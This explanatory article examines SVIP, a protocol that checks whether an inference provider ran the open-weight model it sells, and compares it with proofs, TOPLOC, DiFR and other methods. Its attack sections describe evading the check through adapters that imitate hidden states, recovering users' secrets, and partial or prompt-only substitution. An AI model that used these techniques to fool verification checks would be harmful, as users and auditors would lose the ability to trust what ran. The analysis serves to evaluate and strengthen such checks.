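# SVIP: a secret-based protocol for checking which open-source language model a provider ran

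## The problem of knowing which model a provider ran

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, needs far more graphics memory than an ordinary computer has. People who want to use it usually send their prompts to a provider that has suitable hardware and pay for each request. Users cannot tell from the text they receive which model wrote it. A provider could secretly run a model with 7 billion parameters, which needs about a tenth of the memory, and still charge the price of the larger one.

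SVIP is a secret-based protocol for verifiable inference (inference means running a trained model). It checks which open-source language model a provider ran. The provider returns its answer with a small vector (a list of numbers) computed from the model's internal activity, and the user checks the vector with a secret that the provider does not hold. Yifan Sun, Yuhang Li, Yue Zhang, Yuchen Jin and Huan Zhang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Hyperbolic Labs, posted the first version in October 2024 and revised it in May 2025 and January 2026. Two of the five work at Hyperbolic, which runs a marketplace for rented computing power, so they know the setting well and have a commercial interest in a cheap solution. Sun presented the work in a ten-minute talk, *SVIP*, on 30 November 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

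### Tokens, hidden states and open weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the vector based on the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states, and in Llama-3.1-70B each one holds 8,192 numbers. SVIP uses the hidden states of the last layer, from which the model normally computes the probabilities of the next token.

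The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and training sets them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are examples of these open-weight models. Other developers keep their weights private, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. SVIP needs open weights because someone other than the provider has to run the model to build the check.

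To answer a request, the model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, which produces hidden states for all the prompt's tokens. It then generates the completion one token at a time, with another pass through every layer for each new token. The vector in SVIP comes only from the prompt's hidden states.

### Evidence that providers substitute

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that replaces Llama-3.1-405B with the 70B version, or with a quantized copy of the original whose weights are rounded to fewer bits, to save memory and computing time. A provider under heavy load may also reroute requests without intending to defraud anyone. It is harder to establish how often providers do either.

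Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 through their own accounts, often to customers in countries where the developer does not sell. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then audited 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three services, with a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 matched a model other than the one on sale, and three more were unusually far from the official reference. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

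Four of the eleven look less like fraud because they matched a larger or newer model than the one the customer had ordered (GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, for instance), which is unlikely to save money. One of the worst losses of quality also came where the fingerprint raised little suspicion. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers, yet all three resellers' endpoints matched Gemini-2.5-flash, one of them at an unusual distance. The fingerprinting tool was right 96% of the time on six test endpoints whose models the researchers knew. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as support for a suspicion, not as proof. Model swaps probably explain much, but not all, of why many of these endpoints did not deliver what they advertised.

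A second audit, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Internet Measurement Conference, 2026), covers ten commercial gateways, services that offer many developers' models through a single account. Lin, Wan and colleagues asked each model 55 questions five times, for 275 responses per model and gateway. They trained classifiers on features such as the correctness of the answer, the number of reasoning steps and the formatting. For four leading models on the developers' own services, the classifiers recognized the right model in 96% to 98% of responses. Across the gateways, the rate for GPT-5 ranged from 97.09%, level with OpenAI's own service, down to 34.91% and 13.09%. Two gateways also charged more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied, one of them by 62.8%. The results describe the gateways only at the time of testing. A gateway's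 hidden settings could also lower the recognition rate without any change of model, though they are unlikely to explain a rate as low as 13%.

Most of the models in these two audits are closed, so SVIP could not have helped their users. DeepSeek's models are the exception, and four of the six DeepSeek endpoints in the shadow-API audit matched another model, in one case the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. There is less evidence about ordinary hosts of open-weight models, and the problems found are milder. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, includes a survey of 36 endpoints for two open-weight models on the routing service OpenRouter. Ten of these used weights rounded to about four bits, added their own instructions to the prompt or ignored the user's setting for randomness. These changes are less serious than running a 7B model and charging the price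 of a 70B one. The other 26 were classed as honest based on their documentation and a short probe. The audit seldom flagged any of them, but this is weak evidence of honesty because nobody inspected the hardware.

### Parties, threat model and criteria

SVIP involves a user, a provider and a platform. The provider runs the language model on its own hardware and may cheat. The platform is the marketplace that connects users with providers, and it also trains the check and hands out the secrets. The user has to trust the platform, and the protocol assumes that it is honest. The model the user asked for is the specified model, and any model a dishonest provider runs instead is the substitute model.

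Sun and colleagues assume that the provider is a small company or an individual with surplus computing power. To save money, it runs a much smaller model than the one specified, and it will put some effort into hiding the swap. It can return an invented vector, train a small network to imitate the expected one, or pose as a user to collect secrets. An attack that cost as much as running the specified model would save the provider no money.

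SVIP sets five criteria for checking which model a provider ran. The check should seldom fail an honest provider and seldom pass a substitute model. It should require little computing time from the user or the provider and leave the completion unchanged. It should also remain reliable when the provider knows how it works and adapts to it.

Sun and colleagues count a passed check as a "positive", which is the opposite of what many readers expect. Their false negative is therefore an honest provider that fails the check, and their false positive is a dishonest provider that passes. Cai and colleagues, writing on the same problem, use the terms the other way round. Calling an honest provider's failure a "false alarm" and a substitute model's pass a "miss" avoids the confusion.

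### Proofs and penalties

Cryptography offers the strongest guarantee. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short digest that fixes the model's weights, and then sends with each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user learns nothing about the weights from checking it. A provider would have to break the underlying cryptography to cheat. Sun and colleagues concede that SVIP gives no guarantee of this kind, but they object to the time that proofs take. Their example is zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes 803 seconds to prove the answer to one prompt on Llama-2-13B and 3.95 seconds to verify the proof.

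That example is out of date. In August 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a far smaller model, to under 25 seconds. On 2 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, and gave secret model substitution by a routing service as one reason for building it. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor when it processes 24 stretches of text together, an average of roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token stretch. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one processor, for 6.4 cents. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it suits open-weight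 models.

So the wait has shrunk from a quarter of an hour to seconds, or a minute or two for larger models. But proofs still require much more computing than the work they check. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to process the prompt, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a similar range of 70 to 95. A small host that competes on price could not attach such a proof to every answer, though it might attach one occasionally.

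Both systems' proofs also work only for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the software and hardware. The provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply, whereas SVIP leaves the model unchanged. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions.

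A zero-knowledge proof can protect the customers of a closed model, but SVIP cannot, because the platform cannot train the check for a model whose developer will not share it. Song places SVIP among the checks that work only for a verifier who holds the weights. That is slightly unfair, since in SVIP the platform needs the weights, while the user runs two small networks.

Other schemes rely on incentives. In Proof of Sampling, several providers independently compute the same request and compare results, and any provider that deviates pays a penalty. The scheme needs multiple providers that act rationally and do not collude, and Sun and colleagues doubt that a real marketplace can always supply them. In other proposals, the provider commits to a digest of its activations, or someone else reruns the request.

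### Cheaper checks and how a provider gets round them

A user could make the same comparison privately by sending one prompt to two providers. This doubles the bill, and it won't detect a substitution if both run the same substitute. Even two honest providers will often return different answers, because models generate text partly at random and, as Solberg points out, one changed token alters every token after it.

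A user can test a provider with benchmark prompts, questions with known answers on which large models do better than small ones, but the provider can recognize them. Cai and colleagues describe how it could compare each incoming prompt with public test sets, send the matches to the promised model and serve everything else from a cheaper one. Asking the model for its name works no better. In their tests, models gave at most their family and developer and reported their own size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could often make them give a false identity.

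Sun and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller network, to decide from the text of a completion alone whether the specified model had written it. It raised a false alarm on 36.1% of honest completions and missed 58.9% of substitutes, which is no better than guessing. The result reflects the limits of BERT and single completions more than the limits of text in general. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. However, their own classifiers did no better than chance on quantized copies of the same model.

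Text-based audits have improved since then. *API-TAIL* scores each response by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model, corrects the whole batch for the provider's settings, and counts the responses that still stand out. When a provider answered a tenth of 200 requests with a substitute model, the audit detected the fraud at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and the false-alarm rate at honest endpoints stayed below 7%. In one setting, it never detected substitution with the previous release of the same model. The requests for an audit cost less than 16 cents, but the result applies to a batch rather than to any single answer. The auditor also has to run the claimed model to compute the scores, which users who rent a 70B model can't do themselves.

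The provider also has access to the model's hidden states, which are better evidence of which model ran than the text is. Suppose the provider had to return them, and the user had a classifier trained to recognize hidden states from Llama-3.1-70B. The provider could run the real model once on a handful of prompts, store the hidden states and send them back with every later request, whatever the user asked. The classifier would accept them because they did come from Llama-3.1-70B. A working check therefore has to tie what the provider returns to the particular prompt and keep the provider from working out the expected result.

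SVIP does this with a 48-bit secret, which the platform gives to the user. The provider receives only a secret embedding, a vector computed from the secret. It feeds this embedding and the prompt's hidden states into a small network, which produces the vector it returns. The user then runs two other small networks. One computes a label, a list of 128 numbers, from the prompt and the secret. The other tries to predict that label from the returned vector. The platform trains this prediction, called the proxy task, to succeed only on the specified model's hidden states. The provider passes if the predicted label lies within a set distance, the threshold, of the real one.

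## Error rates, costs and resistance to attack in the authors' tests

Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five specified models: Llama-3.1-70B, Falcon-40B, OPT-30B, GPT-NeoX-20B and Llama-2-13B. The number at the end of each name gives the parameters in billions. They used six smaller models as substitutes, ranging from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations with chatbots. For each specified model, they ran the check on 10,000 prompts kept out of the training data and paired each prompt with 30 random secrets.

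The specified models date from 2022 to 2024, and each uses all its parameters for every token, unlike newer designs such as Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers also kept only English text, split it into sentences, and cut or padded each sentence to 48 tokens, so the prompts were shorter than many real requests. How well the check works on long documents is therefore unknown.

### Error rates on single prompts

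Honest providers failed between 3.02% and 4.41% of the checks. This range is weak evidence of the method's quality, because the platform sets the threshold in advance so that about 5% of honest results fail. The rates at which substitute models passed are more informative. No substitute passed more than 2.44% of the time, and substitutes for two of the five specified models almost never passed. For those two, the platform could loosen the threshold to reduce false alarms.

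False alarms became more common when the prompts differed from the training data. On web_questions, a set of short factual questions such as "what kind of money to take to bahamas?", an honest provider of Falcon-40B failed about one check in six.

| Specified model | False alarms, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Highest miss rate, LMSYS-Chat-1M | False alarms, web_questions | Highest miss rate, web_questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
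| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 2.44% | 6.80% | 3.27% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 0.00% | 5.72% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 0.83% | 6.37% | 0.24% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 0.01% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 2.07% | 13.18% | 4.25% |

On ToxicChat, a set of toxic user prompts, false alarms reached 15.35% and misses 6.47%. Sun and colleagues write that the false-alarm rate "increases slightly for some models", which understates a fivefold rise for Falcon-40B. Training on the kind of text the check will face seems to solve the problem, though a platform would have to know roughly what its users will ask. When they trained and tested the check on school mathematics problems, and separately on programming problems, false alarms stayed between 1.03% and 2.28% and misses at or below 1.40%.

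### The substitutes that the tests left out

Every substitute had smaller hidden states (1,600 to 4,096 numbers per token) than the model it replaced (5,120 to 8,192). The network that computes the returned vector accepts only the larger size, so Sun and colleagues stretched the substitute's hidden states by multiplying them by a matrix of random numbers, which also scrambled them. For Llama-2-13B, the six substitutes passed between 1.75% and 2.44% of checks, and hidden states made entirely of random numbers passed 1.97%, so the check could hardly have distinguished a real substitute from noise. These miss rates apply to a provider that swaps the model without trying to imitate the original.

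The tests include no compressed or fine-tuned copy of a specified model and no substitute of similar size. They also leave out Llama-3.1-8B, the obvious cheap replacement for Llama-3.1-70B. A provider has little to gain from a fine-tuned copy or a model of similar size, since either costs about as much to run. Leaving out compressed copies is more serious because compression saves money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls compression "the cost-relevant same-weights cheat", and the survey in *API-TAIL* found hosts that served four-bit weights.

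Tests that use only a model's text often miss compressed copies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three statistical tests of a model's answers, and none reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model was detected in 42% of answers to a prompt that allowed varied replies, but in only 6% of answers to a more predictable prompt, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. SVIP might do better because hidden states carry more information than text. But a compressed copy's hidden states are the same size as the original's and have nearly the same values, so the copy will probably pass far more often than any of the six substitutes did.

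### Running and retraining costs

SVIP adds little computation to each request. On an Nvidia L40S, a data-center graphics card, the provider's part took 0.0017 to 0.0019 seconds per prompt and used 980 MB of memory. The user's part took about 0.0057 seconds and used 1,428 MB. An ordinary computer could also run the user's two networks, but more slowly.

The platform has to train a separate set of networks for each specified model, although all the models can share the network that computes the labels. Retraining on a single L40S took 75 minutes for Llama-2-13B and 85 minutes for Llama-3.1-70B. These times almost certainly exclude running the specified model on the 150,000 training prompts, because they hardly grow with the size of the model, and Llama-3.1-70B in its usual 16-bit form does not fit in that card's memory. Sun and colleagues ran each specified model over the training prompts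 once and stored the hidden states. A platform that does the same can retrain later without repeating this larger computation.

### From many checks to one verdict

A single failed check is weak grounds for accusing a provider, because the false-alarm rate is 3% or more. Sun and colleagues propose that the user check many prompts and call the provider honest if the share of passes reaches a set threshold.

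Their theorem applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If the user checks B prompts, the chance that the share of passes falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2Bt²), and the same limit applies to exceeding it by t or more. Suppose both error rates are 5% and the pass mark is one half. An honest provider then passes 95% of checks on average and a dishonest one 5%, so each is 0.45 away from the mark. With 30 prompts, the chance of rejecting an honest provider is at most exp(−2 × 30 × 0.45²), or about 5 in a million, and the same limit applies to accepting a dishonest one.

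The paper's worked example uses the rates measured for Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-2-7B as the substitute, which are 3.13% false alarms and 0.81% misses. For 30 prompts and a pass mark of one half, it gives the chance of failing an honest provider as 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. This figure comes from approximating the distribution of passes with a normal curve, which is very inaccurate so far from the average. The exact binomial calculation, which the paper does not include, gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper reports the chance of passing a provider that used the substitute as 0.0, and the exact figure is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. All these probabilities are negligible, so the differences don't matter when choosing a provider.

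The assumption that the results are independent matters more. One user's prompts tend to be similar, and if the check handles that kind of prompt badly, false alarms will cluster. Even so, the pass mark of one half tolerates many false alarms. At the 15.98% false-alarm rate for Falcon-40B on web_questions, an honest provider would fail only about three in a million batches of 30, provided that the failures are otherwise independent.

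### Substituting on some of the prompts

A low pass mark protects honest providers, but it also protects those that cheat part of the time. In the Llama-3.1-70B example, the specified model passes 96.87% of checks and the substitute 0.81%. If a provider uses the substitute for a share s of the prompts, the expected pass rate is 0.9687 − 0.9606s, which stays above the pass mark of one half until s reaches 48.8%. The provider could therefore use the substitute for almost half of all prompts and still pass on average. In a test of 30 prompts, the observed rate can differ from the expected rate by chance, but a provider that used the substitute for a third of them would pass the test about 97% of the time. Checking more prompts would make that provider more likely to pass, because the observed rate would be closer to the expected one.

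A stricter threshold would catch much of this substitution. Suppose the user checks 100 prompts and tolerates no more than six failures. At the same error rates, an honest provider fails this test 3.8% of the time, and a provider that substitutes on a tenth of the prompts passes only 2.3% of the time. But choosing such a threshold depends on knowing the false-alarm rate. If the user's questions resemble those in web_questions, where the rate for Llama-3.1-70B is 13.18%, an honest provider fails the same test 98% of the time.

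Sun and colleagues suggest a different remedy for providers that switch models occasionally. It uses expectation-maximization, which estimates quantities that nobody observes directly. The user starts by guessing the pass rate of the specified model, the pass rate of the substitute, and the share of prompts that the specified model answered. The user then calculates from these guesses the probability that the specified model answered each prompt, and uses those probabilities to update the guesses. The user repeats these two steps until the values stop changing.

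This can't work as they describe it, because each prompt gives only a pass or a fail. The order of the results carries no information in their model, so the user learns only the overall pass rate, and many combinations of the three quantities produce the same rate. If 90% of checks pass, the false-alarm rate may be 10% and the provider honest, or the false-alarm rate may be 3.13% and the provider substituting on about 7% of prompts. The procedure's estimates stop changing after one round, at values that depend on the starting guesses. This problem is well known in statistics. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) uses the same mixture of two yes-or-no variables as its simple example of a model whose parameters cannot be determined from data.

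More results per prompt could in principle help separate the three quantities. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) studies the same equations for language models that grade answers. Three independent ratings of each item are enough in that setting. If the ratings are correlated to an unknown degree, it generally takes five, and if they always agree, no number is enough. Results from repeating a prompt under the same secret would almost always agree, because the same model would return essentially the same vector. Repeating it under new secrets would require more resources, and the provider could run a different model each time.

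The practical solution is to measure the two error rates beforehand on prompts like the user's own. The user can then calculate the share of substituted prompts from the overall pass rate. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate but little on the substitute's pass rate, which was close to zero for all six substitutes.

### Imitating the hidden states

A provider that wants to use a substitute model on every prompt has to pass the check without running the specified model. Sun and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In the first, the provider runs both models on some prompts and trains a small network, called an adapter, to turn the substitute's hidden states into imitations of the specified model's. It then runs only the substitute and the adapter.

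The authors tested the adapter attack on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, with three substitutes for each and 30 different secrets. For each secret, they trained an adapter on a limited number of prompts and measured how often its output passed the check on new prompts. They counted an attack as successful at a pass rate of 50%. For Llama-2-13B, the attack failed with up to about 400 training prompts. For Llama-3.1-70B, it failed with up to about 600 prompts using the larger substitutes and 800 using the smaller ones.

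The proposed defense against adapter attacks is to replace the secret after 400 to 600 prompts. If an adapter works only for the secret it was trained on, preparing for each new secret requires running the specified model hundreds of times, so the provider saves little or nothing before the secret expires.

That condition is doubtful. The specified model's hidden states do not depend on the secret, which is used only afterward, as an extra input to the network that computes the returned vector. The weights are public, so the provider can also run the specified model on as many of its own prompts as its computing budget allows, regardless of the platform's limit on users' prompts. Sun and colleagues trained and tested each adapter under the same secret, and they report no test of an adapter under a different one. If adapters do work under a new secret, the provider needs to train one only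 once, and replacing the secret does not stop the attack.

An attack that succeeds on fewer than 50% of prompts is also useful to a provider that substitutes only part of the time. With an adapter that passes the check on 30% of prompts, the provider could use the substitute model for about 70% of requests and still average above a 50% pass mark.

### Recovering the secret

In the second attack, the provider tries to recover a user's secret. It normally receives only the secret embedding, but it can pose as a user, collect secrets along with their embeddings, and train a network to predict the secret from the embedding. Once it knows a user's secret, it can compute the label for any prompt and search for a vector that produces that label, without using a language model. This search succeeded 99.90% of the time against a simpler version of the protocol that uses no secret.

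Sun and colleagues trained such networks on between 1,000 and one million pairs and tested them on 1,000 new embeddings. With up to 10,000 pairs, the networks recovered no secrets. With 100,000 they recovered 1.2% to 6.4%, depending on the specified model. With 200,000 they recovered 12.4% to 40.1%, and with one million they recovered 59.9% to 92.3%.

The claim that SVIP can safely handle 80 to 120 million prompts comes from combining the results of the two attacks. The platform replaces each secret after 400 to 600 prompts, so 200,000 secrets cover 80 to 120 million prompts. It then retrains the whole protocol, which makes the pairs an attacker has collected useless. The estimate is cautious in allowing for an attacker who obtains every secret the platform issues. But the protocol counts as secure as long as an attacker recovers fewer than half of the secrets, and with 200,000 pairs an attacker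 could already recover two in five for OPT-30B.

To stay at the level where attackers recovered no secrets in these tests, a platform would have to retrain after 10,000 secrets, which is enough for 4 to 6 million prompts. That is far fewer than the looser standard allows, but still practical, because retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics card. The platform would also need to limit how many secrets one party can collect through multiple accounts.

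Sun and colleagues' result of zero successes at 10,000 pairs covers only one way of finding the secret, and they counted an attempt as a success only if the network got all 48 bits right. A secret with one wrong bit might produce a label close enough to pass, but they do not report how often that happens. For the same prompt, two different secrets gave labels within the threshold of each other 0.13% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.53% of the time for Llama-2-13B. A blind guess is therefore very unlikely to pass, but these figures are little evidence about nearly correct secrets, because randomly chosen secrets differ in about half their bits.

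A provider posing as a user also obtains the two networks that users run. It could run the specified model on a few prompts, compute the labels that the proxy task predicts, and search for a secret that would produce them. The tests do not cover this attack, which would not require collecting secrets and embeddings.

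## What a passed check shows, and its use in AI governance

The vector that a provider returns in SVIP depends on the user's prompt, the secret embedding and the model that processed the prompt. It does not depend on the completion. A passed check is therefore evidence that the specified model processed the prompt, but not that it wrote the completion the user paid for.

A provider could process each prompt with the specified model, return a genuine vector, and write the answer with a cheaper model. The check would pass as often as it does for an honest provider. How much this saves depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that models often process prompt tokens three to five times as fast as they generate new ones, because they can process the prompt in parallel. At those speeds, a 50-token prompt accounts for only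 2% to 3% of the work on a request with a 500-token answer. If the prompt is a 5,000-token document and the answer has 200 tokens, the prompt accounts for more than 80% of the work, so the provider saves little. The provider still needs enough memory to hold the specified model, so small hosts without that memory can't cheat this way.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the check uses only the prompt, but write that this gives "sufficient signal for effective verification in our setting". That is fair for the substitution they tested, where the provider runs only the cheap model. As future work, they suggest computing the vector from both the prompt and the completion. In the 50-token example, a cheating provider would then have to pass all 550 tokens through the specified model, which would take roughly 22% to 35% of the work of an honest answer instead of 2% to 3%. Cheating would be less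 profitable but still possible. Karvonen and colleagues point out that checks on internal states show only that a text and its activations are consistent, and a model can process text that it did not write.

A pass also doesn't rule out hidden instructions, because the provider can compute the vector from the user's own prompt and then add instructions before generating the answer. Failures are more informative, because an honest provider very rarely fails half of 30 checks. A failed batch therefore suggests a different model, a technical fault or prompts unlike the training data.

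### Objections from other researchers

With every answer, an SVIP provider returns a vector produced by a trained four-layer network, so there are no separate test requests for the provider to recognize. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) incorrectly describes SVIP as a linear projection of a hidden state that the verifier requests after the user has been served. Under that description, a dishonest provider could answer the verifier's requests with the real model and serve everyone else from a substitute. The objection is still partly right, because nothing ties the vector to the text the user receives.

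Liu's experiment adds little to this point. Liu built an SVIP-style baseline for two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, and reports that it missed all 11 substitutes. But Liu assumed that the provider answered every check with the real model, so the baseline compared the real model with itself and could not have detected any substitute. The baseline also used Liu's own scoring rule instead of SVIP's trained networks.

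In Liu's alternative, the provider publishes a commitment to a summary of the model's internal features at each position in the text. The verifier chooses positions at random and asks to see the summaries there. This caught all 11 substitutes, but Liu assumed in that test that the provider committed to the substitute's features. A provider could instead generate the text with the substitute, run the real model over it, commit to the real features and pass. Liu considered this case separately and found that it took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would gain almost nothing. That figure comes from a single system, and the estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite suggests that the saving would often be larger.

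Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) object in *TOPLOC* that SVIP needs a trusted third party to retrain the check, and that a provider can obtain secrets by becoming a client. Sun and colleagues defend the third party by comparing it to a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites. They argue that somebody has to prepare the check once for everyone because individual users lack the resources to do it themselves.

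The comparison with certificate authorities is only partly convincing. Outsiders can inspect their certificates, but SVIP's users cannot confirm that the platform trained the check well or kept its secrets from a favored provider. The platform also earns money from the transactions it is supposed to police. But it would lose customers if they stopped trusting it, and Sun and colleagues rely on that incentive.

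Posing as a client would help a provider less than it might seem, because each user has a separate secret and the provider would learn only its own. To recover other users' secrets, it would first have to collect a great many of its own, and Sun and colleagues propose limiting how often the platform issues new ones.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, add that training a check for each model can be expensive and that security depends on continually replacing the secrets. The expense is modest for a company that hosts large models, because the training prompts total only about 7 million tokens. The dependence on fresh secrets is a more serious weakness, because if a platform stopped replacing them, honest providers would still pass and users would see no sign that the check had become easier to cheat.

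### How the alternatives compare

TOPLOC covers the completion as well as the prompt. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer's hidden states and packs them into 258 bytes. A verifier later runs the specified model over the whole text and compares the values. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method told four models apart and detected hidden instructions without error. It could also distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, but only by a small margin.

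Ong and colleagues list SVIP as needing 20 KB of data per token, but SVIP sends about 4 KB per prompt. The larger figure matches the size of one uncompressed hidden state of Llama-2-13B. More importantly, TOPLOC needs a verifier who can run the model, which SVIP's users cannot do. Ong and colleagues also concede that TOPLOC cannot detect a provider that writes the text with a small model and then passes it through the large one.

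DiFR deals with that problem by controlling the randomness. The provider and the verifier agree on the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, and the verifier runs the specified model over the answer to see which tokens it would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens match when both use the same model, and the method scores how far the others deviate. A provider can pass only by returning nearly the same tokens as the specified model would have chosen, which is all the user needs. Within 300 tokens, the scores almost perfectly separated the original model from 4-bit compressed copies, which SVIP's tests did not include. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier can check a random sample of answers. If a provider does not share its seed, the verifier can set the randomness to zero.

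Anchuri and colleagues have the server commit to all the intermediate values of the computation. The client then checks a few random chains of calculations from the output back to the input, without running the whole model again. Preparing this evidence takes milliseconds, whereas full proofs take minutes in the systems they compare. Their guarantee applies only to models whose outputs differ substantially from those of the specified model, so a good compressed copy might pass. Song's FlashProve-Next also samples parts of the computation, and it works on closed models. At its default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the work and still pass, much as SVIP's pass mark of one half lets a provider substitute another model on almost half of the prompts.

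Another approach uses trusted hardware, where the chip itself signs a statement of which software it is running. This takes little computing time, and nobody has to repeat the computation. Song objects that users then have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the security guarantees may not always hold in practice.

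Their own system, Maverick, is the most direct challenge to SVIP because it lets the client check the whole answer without a platform or a secret. The server does the large matrix multiplications and sends the results to the client. The client tests them against random combinations of values, using tables that anyone can prepare and check in advance, and does the remaining steps itself. With Llama 4, a laptop without a separate graphics card produced 7 to 15 tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics card produced 24 to 33.

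Maverick adds almost no work for the server. However, both clients had a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the server has to use weights rounded to whole numbers. This rounding changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by at most 0.2%. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead bases verification on methods that hide the prompt from the server, but those methods add significant overhead.

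Full cryptographic proofs differ in how much of an answer they cover. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. For 4,096 tokens, the proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, and Solberg notes that an answer the provider cut short still passes as a shorter answer.

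| Method | What the evidence covers | Who runs the model again | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIP | The prompt | Nobody, after the platform has trained the check | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt |
| TOPLOC | Prompt and completion, but not which model wrote the text | A verifier | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the second run |
| DiFR | The choice of each token in the answer | A verifier, on a sample of answers | The second run |
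| Sampled commitments (Anchuri and colleagues) | Random parts of the computation | Nobody | Milliseconds to prepare |
| Trusted hardware | The software on the chip | Nobody | Special chips and trust in their maker |
| Maverick | The whole answer | Nobody; the client repeats the smaller steps | Client computing and a fast connection |
| Sable | The whole answer | Nobody | 41 to 50 times the original computing time |

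### Uses in AI governance

Sun and colleagues give a commercial reason for SVIP, that a platform has to keep its users' trust to stay profitable. They make no claim about regulation or international agreements. SVIP can serve those purposes only where its assumptions hold: a trusted party has access to the weights, the user wants to know which model ran, and the provider's motive for cheating is to save money.

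Checking that hosts run the open-weight models they sell meets all three conditions. A marketplace could remove hosts that fail a batch of checks, and a consumer regulator could send its own test prompts. But the problem may often be that a host runs a degraded copy of the right model, which SVIP may not detect. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model used software tools. Since the marketplace needs the weights anyway, it could use SVIP on every prompt and DiFR on a small sample of complete answers.

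Certification is a harder use case. Anchuri and colleagues want a way to prove that the model in use is the one certified as properly trained. They also describe "fairwashing", in which a company serves a biased model to the public and an unbiased one to auditors. Such a company is not trying to save computing time, so it may be willing to run both models on every prompt, which would let it pass SVIP's check. The uncertified model could also be a fine-tuned version of the certified one, which SVIP's tests did not cover. Zero-knowledge proofs suit this case better because they tie each answer to the certified weights and work for closed models.

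Some proposed rules depend on which model a company uses. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. SVIP cannot detect a banned model, because a failed check does not show which model ran. An agency could instead require each contractor to name an approved model and pass the check for it. Passing would be some evidence that the approved model had processed the prompts, but a banned model could still have written the answers.

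The check compares a model with its declared weights but does not show where those weights came from. If a company fine-tuned a Chinese model and gave it a new name, the platform would train the check on the renamed model, which would then pass. The contractor and its provider might also both want to hide which model they were using. Anyone who holds the secret can construct a passing vector without running a language model, so the agency could not rely on the contractor's records. It would have to send the prompts and keep the secrets itself.

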